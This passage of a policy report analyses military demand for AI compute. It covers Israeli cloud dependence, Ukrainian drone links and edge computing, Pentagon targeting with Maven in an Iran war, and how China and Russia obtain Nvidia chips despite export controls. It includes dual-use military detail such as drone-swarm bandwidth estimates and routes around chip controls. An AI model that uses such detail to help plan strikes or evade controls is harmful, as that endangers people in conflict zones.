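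Unit 8200 did lose access to some recordings. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, a report on American court filings from October 2026, describes a prosecution that relies on recordings of an alleged participant in the 7 October attack. Israel's security service told the FBI that it had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access to the cloud services that held them. The unit had reportedly made extra backups before the block, but either they did not include these recordings or investigators could not access them.

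Lawfare describes the cutoff as a "kill switch" that a private company can use against a government's surveillance programme. It had limited effect in this case because the unit had warning and at least one other willing supplier. If Amazon and Google had also refused, Israel would have had to delete much of the data or build its own storage. Refusal may become more common, since The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans stricter checks before making deals with security agencies. But Microsoft based its investigation on business records and never looked at the military's data, so a customer could still hide what it was doing.

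### Ukraine's links and electricity

Ukrainian units at the front depend heavily on Starlink satellite terminals. This is the main reason Kaluderovic (2026), in the Atlantic Council paper *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, thinks communications will limit them before chips do. A terminal sends at most about 30 megabits a second, so moving Unit 8200's archive over one would have taken nearly 70 years. In the first months of the invasion, Ukraine moved more than ten petabytes of government, university and company data to Western clouds, where Russian missiles could not reach it. Kaluderovic thinks those clouds have enough storage and computing capacity, but doubts whether soldiers can access them while Russia is attacking the connection.

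Kaluderovic opens with an imagined battle near Kharkiv. A commander launches 800 drones coordinated by software in a distant data centre. After 18 minutes, Russian jammers cut the link. The drones carry on with their last instructions, but the Russian guns and air defences have moved, and nobody can redirect the drones. She says this has not happened, so the scenario only illustrates a risk.

The arithmetic behind it is more persuasive. One high-definition video feed takes about 10 megabits a second, and a Starlink terminal can send 10 to 30. Video from 1,000 drones would take 10 gigabits a second, which would require about 330 to 1,000 terminals. If the drones processed the video themselves and sent only what they found, Kaluderovic estimates that the total would fall to 100 megabits a second, which four to ten terminals could carry.

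Compute near the front can make up for missing bandwidth. Some Ukrainian interceptor drones already process camera images on board. They lock on to a Russian drone by sight and then switch off their radio, so there is no radio link to jam.

Kaluderovic proposes four layers of computing, each for different conditions:

| Layer | Main work | Dependence on links |
|---|---|---|
| Western cloud, outside Ukraine | Training models, analysing data from the whole theatre | Needs fast, steady long-distance links |
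| Hardened data centres in western Ukraine | Command, logistics, combining sensor data by region | Survives the loss of links abroad |
| Servers with brigades and battalions | Coordinating hundreds of drones, passing targets to weapons | Needs only local links |
| Chips on drones, vehicles and sensors | Recognising targets, avoiding obstacles, keeping formation | Needs none |

She puts the cost of a battalion's server node at $2 million, or $5 million with hardening, backup power and cooling. She argues that a $3 million node coordinating 500 drones is a better buy than $3 million worth of uncoordinated drones, but doesn't explain where the $3 million figure comes from. At $5 million, the node costs $10,000 per drone, compared with $300 for a Ukrainian guidance module. But the module is destroyed when its drone attacks, while the node can coordinate a new group the next day. If it handled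 500 drones a day, its cost per drone would fall to about $300 after 33 days and $100 after 100 days. The node's value therefore depends on how long it survives, and its heat and radio signals would help Russia find it.

Starlink is also a single point of failure. Kaluderovic cites a global outage in July 2025 that disrupted Ukrainian military communications, and warns that jamming, a cyberattack or a change of company policy could do the same. She thinks Ukraine has no substitute that could sustain its present pace of command, and that without Starlink its way of fighting would collapse within days. She recommends backup links that do not use radio, such as optical fibre trailing from a drone, or laser beams between a "mother" drone and a server node near the front.

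Her argument about electricity is less convincing. Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half the pre-war total, and some Ukrainians have gone without power for up to four days. Kaluderovic argues that the damage makes domestic data centres harder to run, which makes Ukraine more dependent on foreign ones that Russia can cut off. But military computing need not take much power. The 470 H100s estimated for Maven's busiest day would draw about half a megawatt, which diesel generators could supply. Blackouts are therefore a much more serious problem for a country that wants large data centres of its own than for an army that needs a few well-protected rooms.

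She also compares Ukraine's 58 data centres with Russia's 251. Having more sites makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them all at once, but the number of sites doesn't measure how many chips they hold. Russia can connect its data centres to its headquarters by buried fibre, which jammers cannot affect, though Ukrainian drones can strike the buildings.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

According to DefenseScoop, Stanley said American forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help in 38 days, which is about 342 a day. Maven gathers data from many sensors, displays it on one map and helps staff move a target from detection to attack, so AI did not necessarily find every target. Analysts could have chosen some of them years earlier. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives 13,000 as the number of strikes, which would differ from the number of targets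 if some were hit more than once.

They also write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces struck most of those targets on the first day, they struck an average of about 324 a day over the remaining 37 days.

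A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain such a fall, because the same software and chips were still there on the second day. Planners usually save up targets for the opening of a war, so there may have been fewer good ones left. Crews also need rest, aircraft need maintenance, and missile stocks run down. Indirect signs suggest that munitions mattered, such as the Pentagon's later use of Maven to track its stocks and the senators' decision to put money for munitions in the regular defence bill. The best evidence would be a daily count of approved targets still waiting for a weapon. A long queue would suggest a shortage of munitions or aircraft, while an empty one would suggest a lack of targets or slow approval.

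Human review is harder to recognise as a limit, because commanders can speed it up by spending less time on each target. Suppose 20 people spend 12 hours a day checking targets. With 1,000 targets a day, they have about 14 minutes for each, and with the 5,000 that Maven can reportedly process, they have less than three. Approvals keep rising, so review does not look like a bottleneck, but the reviewers miss more mistakes.

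Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will trust a language model's targets too much, because people tend to over-trust advice from machines and the model presents its targets in fluent prose with precise coordinates. They cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. A model that can look up reports in Maven should do better than one answering from memory, but they think the Pentagon has not done enough to find out how it fails. A strategy adopted in January 2026 requires the Pentagon to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of release. It also set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pentagon's main AI projects, which the Pentagon missed.

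Any shortage of compute was most likely on the Pentagon's secret networks. Stanley's token count implies only about 21 H100s, but even those have to be in a building cleared for the data.

### Why secret work stays off commercial chips

Security rules allow classified work to run only in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. According to *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (QOSHE, 2026), an opinion article by Major Katherine Carroll of the US Space Force, these data centres are typically on military bases, have no connection to commercial networks and employ only US citizens. A commercial data centre may employ foreign nationals and has weaker physical security.

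The precautions are there because a chip normally has to decrypt data to calculate with it, even if an army encrypts that data while storing and sending it. Someone who controls the machine may be able to copy secrets from its memory during the calculation, or find traces left afterwards. Newer chips can keep more of the data encrypted while they work, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A force would also need a secure way to move data out of its closed network and bring the results back.

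Carroll describes two ways to prepare for a sudden increase in classified work. The Pentagon can fill its own secure centres with spare chips, as the Stratus programme has begun to do with GPUs. Those chips might sit idle between crises and still be too few in a war with China. She prefers to let the military use commercial chips in an emergency, with software controlling who can see the data and erasing it afterwards. Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government data with software controls. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree in advance to lend the military their aircraft in a crisis.

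She thinks access to commercial chips could cut the time to retrain an important model from weeks to days. That saving matters most for large models, since one chip can retrain a small target detector in about a day. She concedes that software controls can fail. The arrangement would also have to be in place before a crisis, because writing the security rules, testing the software and clearing the staff can't be done quickly.

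An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that when Israeli officers asked about the risk of giving their information to an outside company, they were told the value far outweighed the risk. The army says it kept classified information and attack systems off the public clouds, but +972 Magazine found that it had stored some intelligence with Amazon. About a third of the army's Azure purchases were for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Such a system can run a cloud company's software on the army's own servers, which gives the army better software but no access to the company's millions of chips.

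### Eight suppliers and data centres on bases

The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 mostly give more companies permission to supply AI for its most secret networks. Before them, one supplier of frontier AI was authorised, according to Kane and Chaudhry. DefenseScoop lists eight under the agreements: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. More suppliers give the Pentagon a choice of models and a fallback if one company refuses a job. The agreements do not themselves put chips in secure rooms, and each system still needs official approval to operate and to connect to the network. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing, staff or legal capacity to match.

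Data centres on military bases could help provide rooms for secret work. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reported in June that the Army's call to industry for ideas had drawn 200 proposals. By November, the Army was offering developers land at nine bases. Bases already have fences and guards, but a commercial data centre there could not run secret work unless its owner separated the part of the building used for that work from outside networks, staffed it with cleared citizens and obtained approval.

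Given the state of the grid, it makes sense that the Army insists each developer bring a power plant. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes the problem in PJM, the electricity market that covers 13 states and Washington, DC. Companies plan data centres there that would draw 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 per cent of the region's summer peak in 2025. At about a kilowatt per chip, that would run more H100s than the world's stock in mid-2026. Sofi notes that developers inflate the total by proposing the same project in several places.

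Military computing needs very little of the planned 48.5 gigawatts. A 10-megawatt centre, large enough for Maven's busiest day, would use about 0.02 per cent of it. Arms factories may suffer more from the competition for power. PJM's region has 55 per cent of America's capacity to make titanium and half of its capacity to make aluminium. CSIS estimates that, in a mobilisation against an equal opponent, munitions and drones would account for about 60 per cent of the extra electricity that defence manufacturing needs. If data centres used up the electricity that missile factories needed, expanding compute could reduce the military's supply of missiles.

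### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon lost an AI supplier at about the time it was going to war with Iran. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Central Command was using Claude at the start of the war.

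Replacing Claude has taken far longer than the 38-day air campaign. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate substitute. The military was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from important systems. Changing models is slow even when another company is willing to supply one, because staff have written instructions and built tools around the old model and have to test the new one on the same work.

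A new model may also need new hardware, as the intelligence agencies found when they could not run the latest ChatGPT on their older chips. A force with spare modern chips on its secret networks could have switched suppliers more easily, so extra compute has some value as insurance, even if it is idle most of the time.

The military had an earlier warning in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the contract. It now owns the Maven platform, which the government paid to develop, and licenses it back to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, starting with the data. Using an open-weight model would be a cheaper but partial remedy, since the developer cannot take back a copy that runs on the military's own chips. The military would have to accept a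 model some months behind the best, and would still need engineers to maintain it.

### Attacks on data centres

Ukraine moved its records abroad in 2022 because Russian missiles could destroy the servers at home. The war with Iran showed that cheap weapons can also reach large commercial sites. In March 2026 Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Customers of a damaged site can move their work to another region only if they have already copied their data there and that region has spare capacity.

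A strike that destroys chips need not destroy the model running on them. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, and a link of 10 gigabits a second could copy it to another site in about 13 minutes. Replacing the hardware takes much longer, because new chips need a building with power and cooling. Moving a large archive takes longer than copying a model but less time than replacing hardware. The transfer from the Netherlands took days over very fast connections.

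Secret networks are more vulnerable to losing a site than commercial ones because they have fewer places to move the work. If a force keeps 1,000 cleared chips at two equal sites and loses one site, it has 500 chips left. That would be enough if 40 per cent of the chips were normally in use, but if 62.5 per cent were, a fifth of the work would be delayed. Spreading the same chips evenly over ten sites would limit the loss from one strike to 100, though the force would have ten buildings to guard and power.

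Carroll's plan to borrow commercial chips would give the military many more fallback sites. It would also give an enemy a reason to strike those sites, since a civilian building can become a lawful target when it makes an effective contribution to military action. The owners, and the hospitals and banks that use the same machines, would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

### Opponents without equal AI

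Neither Hamas nor Iran had AI to match its opponent's. Israeli soldiers overloaded their own army's servers, so the episode shows how much compute an army can need for itself, but not how much it would need to outdo a rival. An opponent with comparable AI could deliberately add to the load. If it flooded the phone network with a million fake calls an hour, an agency that transcribed everything would need twice as many chips, and its listeners would have to work out which calls were real.

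The wars in Gaza and Iran also don't show what happens when an enemy can cut an army off from its data centres. American network use quadrupled during the Iran war, so the links held up well enough to carry the extra traffic. Against China, which can attack satellites and undersea cables, the Pentagon might have the same problem as Ukraine, over much greater distances.

Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, though Ukraine borrows much of its compute from the West and Russia depends on China for drone technology. According to Kaluderovic, a tactic that works for a Ukrainian drone unit on Monday may fail by Friday, and the unit has to adapt it again by the following Monday. Retraining a small detector takes about 31 hours on one H100, well under a week, so collecting and labelling new footage is more likely to cause the delay. If two equal opponents used AI to shorten that week to a day,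 one chip would be too slow. Ten chips would cut the training to about three hours, but it would still require footage of the enemy's new decoys.

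## Whether denying chips holds a military back: China and Russia

The United States has restricted sales of nearly all advanced electronics to Russia since February 2022. Since October 2022 it has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow China's military. If compute limits what a military can do with AI, losing access to the best chips should have held both countries back.

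The effect of the chip controls on China's military is hard to measure. Researchers have no similar country that kept its access to compare China with, military capability is mostly secret, and many chips got through anyway. The Chinese government was also pushing companies towards Chinese chips in the same years, so a move away from Nvidia may be due as much to that policy as to the controls. Outsiders can mainly see what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has tried to buy.

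### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules barred the A100, then Nvidia's most common data-centre chip, and the newer H100. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply and sold both in China until Washington restricted them too in October 2023. Washington partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to sales of the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold in the United States, and the chips had to pass independent tests there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

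Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have increased the computing power available to China by roughly a fifth to a third, depending on the estimate used for the existing total.

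More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, which was cleared to buy 150,000, was already on the list, but Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on it when Commerce approved their purchases. Tencent is best known for games and the messaging service WeChat, so its listing doesn't show that the army would have used its chips.

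Far fewer chips arrived than Commerce approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia had delivered none by May and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending in October, which would be some 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

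Beijing was also limiting imports. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Those would be worth around $18 billion, far more than Nvidia has recorded in sales, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the reported number is too high. Either way, the 2026 opening was too small and too short to show what the PLA would do with a plentiful supply.

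In mid-November the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) extended its controls to rented compute. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Russia and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

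Although 750 H100s is very little for a company training frontier models, it could be a lot for an army. Maven's busiest day would have taken about 470 if the work had come in evenly through the day. A Chinese company could rent that many abroad without reaching the threshold and pass the results to the PLA. Other rules forbid supplying military users, but a data centre would have to know who the user was.

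Congress has considered going further. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify that exported chips would not help an adversary's military, and would let Congress block sales. A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, but neither chamber had passed it by June, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over rented compute, was still a proposal in November. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that Washington did not yet need further limits on older Nvidia chips.

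### What the Chinese military asked for

PLA units publish requests for proposals that describe what they want and invite companies to bid. In the Georgetown CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the relevant ones against the original Chinese.

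The PLA's requests cover a wide range of military uses of AI. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find ships and submarines, jam satellites, make deepfakes and recognise faces behind masks. Projects to map ocean conditions needed so much computing that the PLA also requested storage and computing resources for them.

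Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The published requests exclude classified work, and they do not show whether the PLA received working products. Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for semiconductors to later research, so their conclusion that looser export controls would help the PLA rests on a small part of the evidence they collected.

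Two of the three researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, developed that conclusion in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They refer to hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but acknowledge that they cannot assess from the documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The largest count of chip requests comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator model: 177 name the A100, 70 the A800, 58 the H100 and 17 the H800. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. Some of the A100 records date from before the ban, and the A800 was legal for about a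 year. The H100 records are a cleaner measure of demand for banned chips because the United States restricted the H100 at about the time it went on sale.

Individual requests were mostly small. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, for example, describes a notice from the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The notice covered several server purchases, including one server with eight H100s.

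| Date | Buyer | Hardware | Stated use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Cyber unit in Beijing | Four servers with A100s | Running hashcat, a password-cracking tool | The New York Times |
| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core hours, with V100s or A100s available | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2025 | Logistics department | Several servers, including one with eight H100s | AI and general computing | Exovera |
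| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, using language models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | PLA unit | One server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | McFaul and Bresnick |

Even the 10 million core hours would not need a large machine. If the figure refers to ordinary processor cores, about 1,140 of them running for a year could supply it, and nine modern servers might hold that many.

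### From a request to a delivery

The records WireScreen used show that PLA units requested chips and that suppliers agreed to deliver them. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not indicate whether the controlled chips reached the PLA. Without evidence of delivery, they do not establish that the units could use the chips. WireScreen nevertheless describes the PLA as "acquiring" chips, and John Costello, who wrote its report, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

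Suppliers probably fulfilled some of these contracts. In 2022 a company called Sitonholy won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong. Two years later the US government sanctioned it for acquiring American products to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction suggests that officials had evidence that Sitonholy had fulfilled other contracts, though it doesn't prove that the company fulfilled this one.

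The largest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology. That is about $116,000 per computer, well below the roughly $300,000 that a server with eight H100s typically cost. The cluster may have used older chips, Chinese chips or fewer chips per machine, so the price is not evidence that the university obtained thousands of H100s.

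C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, also found small orders by civilian institutions in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, sometimes hidden inside larger orders. Some of these institutions have ties to defence companies, but their stated purposes for the chips include medical research and a "smart classroom". C4ADS (2026) also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, which would buy about 450 chips at the average price in the contracts. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

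The total is certainly larger. The Wire China cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. If China's military obtained 2 per cent of those, it would have 2,800, more than it asks for in most of its published requests.

The PLA can also use chips without owning them. Its logistics force signed a contract worth about $2.8 million with Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing time. At one to two dollars per chip-hour, that would pay for 160 to 320 chips running for a year. The PLA sends its jobs to a data centre inside China, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The November rule on rented compute targets data centres in other countries, so it would not prevent this.

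### What small orders mean

Supporters of the controls can argue that the PLA would not keep asking for banned chips, despite the trouble of getting them, if Chinese ones were just as good. A unit that wants an H100 may have to pay more, use an obscure supplier and repeat the tender if nobody bids. WireScreen found military buyers combining Nvidia chips with approved Chinese servers so that the purchase looked domestic.

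But these units may want Nvidia chips for reasons other than speed. Programmers have written a lot of software for Nvidia's products, and a small unit may find it cheaper to buy a familiar chip than to rewrite its programs. One cyber unit bought A100s and A800s along with American security equipment, apparently to build a test range. If it wanted to practise attacks on American systems, even a faster Chinese chip would not have been a substitute for American hardware. So although the repeated requests are good evidence that some units prefer Nvidia, they only weakly suggest that those units would fail without it.

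Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from the same requests. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs." Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* repeats another argument from The New York Times, that advanced AI systems usually run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested.

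"A few dozen" is probably too low. WireScreen's figures for the A100, A800, H100 and H800 total 322 records. If each record were a separate order, that would mean 322 chips at one chip per order, or about 2,600 at one eight-chip server per order. This is only a rough range, because some orders were larger, some failed, and several records may concern the same purchase. Even 2,600 chips would provide less than a thousandth of the computing power available to China.

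A military unit can run a finished frontier model on far fewer than the 100,000 chips needed to train or serve one, so the comparison with that number is misleading. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three PLA requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model's 671 billion parameters at one byte each, so the units seem to have asked for what one copy of the model needed.

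A few chips can also do a lot of work. On the assumptions used earlier for staff work, the 16 H100s that the research laboratory requested could process about a billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is slightly more than the Pentagon reported for its AI agents in the Iran war, though those probably ran on a more capable model. AI could therefore have a large role even when the order is small. A small order also suggests that the role doesn't need many chips, which makes it hard to prevent by restricting them.

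Neither side can rule out that demand is much larger than the published records show. A classified network might have thousands of chips, and units may ask for only as many as they think a supplier can find.

### Models that civilians train

Denying chips to China's AI companies may affect the PLA more than denying them to the PLA itself. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for models made by the civilian companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted it to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui Province wanted it to support simulated cyberattacks.

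Many of these models were trained on American-designed chips. Epoch AI found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90 per cent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024, according to The Wire China. McFaul and Bresnick reason that if the controls slow the companies down, the PLA will have to wait longer for good models.

Chinese companies act as though they are short of chips. Alibaba applied for about 950,000 and got approval for 75,000. When Washington restricted rented compute, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A lack of compute among Chinese developers could explain the wide gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the leading American models, but so could better American methods or data.

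A delay matters to the PLA only for jobs that existing models do badly. The research laboratory wanted its 16 H100s for two models already available, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by further training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Chip restrictions could not have kept the PLA from obtaining Llama, since anyone can copy it.

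The controls have also failed to keep the newest chips from Chinese developers. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. To measure the controls' effect on the PLA, researchers would need to know how much sooner those models would have appeared with unlimited chips, and what the PLA would have used them for.

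### Huawei chips and missing data

Chinese military contractors increasingly build on Huawei's chips. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld found that organisations linked to the PLA were seeking and using them. Reuters could not confirm that demand had grown, as the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, had found.

Charles Sun, a policy analyst, attributes the shift partly to the export controls. In QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), he argues that companies unable to get Nvidia chips have come to depend on hardware the state favours, and that military work is a way to show their loyalty. If he is right, the controls have strengthened the link between China's chip industry and its army. But Beijing would probably have encouraged domestic chips anyway, because it wants a supply that Washington cannot cut off.

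How much this substitution hampers the PLA depends on what it uses the chips for. A slower chip is often good enough to run a finished model, since a data centre can use two in place of one. Training a large model is harder to move to Huawei chips, because thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly and engineers have to adapt their software. A force that mainly wants to run DeepSeek could therefore switch to Huawei long before DeepSeek could do all its training on Huawei chips. Huawei expects to catch up with the most advanced manufacturing within five years.

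More chips would not solve all of the PLA's problems. The CSET researchers also say it lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that China's own defence experts are concerned about how the PLA collects and manages data, the quality of its sensors and its weak testing.

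Compute might make up for some of the missing data. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which could help it estimate how equipment appears to radar and heat sensors. But engineers have to check simulated signatures against real ones, and American radars are harder to obtain than Nvidia chips.

Unreliable suppliers are a further problem for the PLA. Shanxi 100 Trust, a company of 266 people, won some of its largest contracts for adapting DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military work for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. Sun takes this case as a warning against judging China's military AI by the number of contracts. A unit whose supplier exaggerated its own abilities might gain little from better chips.

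### Russia's drones

Russia is a harder test for the view that compute is the limit, because it has much less compute than China. The fastest Russian machine on the public TOP500 list of supercomputers is Chervonenkis, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021 with about 1,600 A100s. Together, those chips are about as fast as 500 H100s in 8-bit operations. Russia has other machines, and some may be secret, but sanctions have made it hard to add more.

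Russia has nevertheless put AI on its drones, including the Lancet, which carries an Nvidia Jetson TX2. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Jetson Orin in a small unit from the Chinese company Leetop. The V2U also compares images from its camera with stored images of the ground, so it can navigate when satellite signals are jammed.

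Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but its Jetson modules are easy to get from other sellers. Nvidia makes them for civilian robots and cameras, and distributors sell them worldwide. Smugglers have sent other American technology to Russia as well as China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). A Jetson module is smaller than a credit card. Ten thousand of the cheapest Jetson Orins, enough for ten thousand drones, do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 100 H100s, which would fill about a dozen heavy servers. To keep the modules out of Russia, inspectors would have to find small parcels among ordinary electronics.

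It is less clear how much the chips help. Russian channels publish videos of successful Lancet attacks but seldom of misses, so the videos can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The estimate Steckler cites for AI-assisted navigation in Ukraine shows how large the benefit could be, but Russian guidance may be better or worse. Examining a captured computer doesn't reveal how often it found the right target.

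Russia can also get round jamming without AI. Many of its drones trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's video. The fibre limits their range and can snag, but jammers cannot affect it. So even if the supply of Jetsons had stopped, Russia could have kept many of its drones flying in heavily jammed areas.

The Russian case is therefore strong evidence that denying data-centre chips will not keep AI off the battlefield. It is much weaker evidence about uses that need a data centre. Russia may have gone without AI agents for intelligence or planning because it lacked the chips, because it lacked the software, or because its commanders did not want them, and the evidence from its drones does not establish which.

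### Projects that could not get their chips

The best evidence that denying chips has hurt the PLA comes from failed tenders. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute for China's cyber force, had more trouble getting chips after Washington tightened its rules in 2022 and 2023. The New York Times reports that some of the institute's tenders for American AI technology were never completed and that it had to relist them in another form. Costello thinks the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements.

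A year's delay is a real setback, and it would matter greatly if a war began during it. But Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, also concludes that the controls did not stop the PLA's access to advanced American compute. A failed tender does not show how much military capability China lost, because the institute might have abandoned the project, moved it to Huawei chips or rented the compute it needed from Paratera.

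Researchers could learn more by following those projects and comparing units whose tenders failed with similar units that got their chips in the same year. Doctrine, budgets and Beijing's policies would be roughly the same for both. If the projects without Nvidia chips finished late, did less or disappeared, compute was holding them back. If they produced equally good systems on Huawei chips, the controls mostly made the PLA spend more money and effort. If both groups stalled because they lacked radar signatures or honest suppliers, more chips would not have helped either group.

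The results would be hard to get, because the PLA publishes what it wants to buy but not how well the equipment works. An intelligence agency could learn more by testing captured equipment, watching exercises or reading internal reports on delayed projects. The comparison would also have to cover large jobs, such as planning a campaign or searching for software flaws, as well as small ones, because a laboratory's success without 16 H100s is little evidence of how a command that needs 16,000 would manage.
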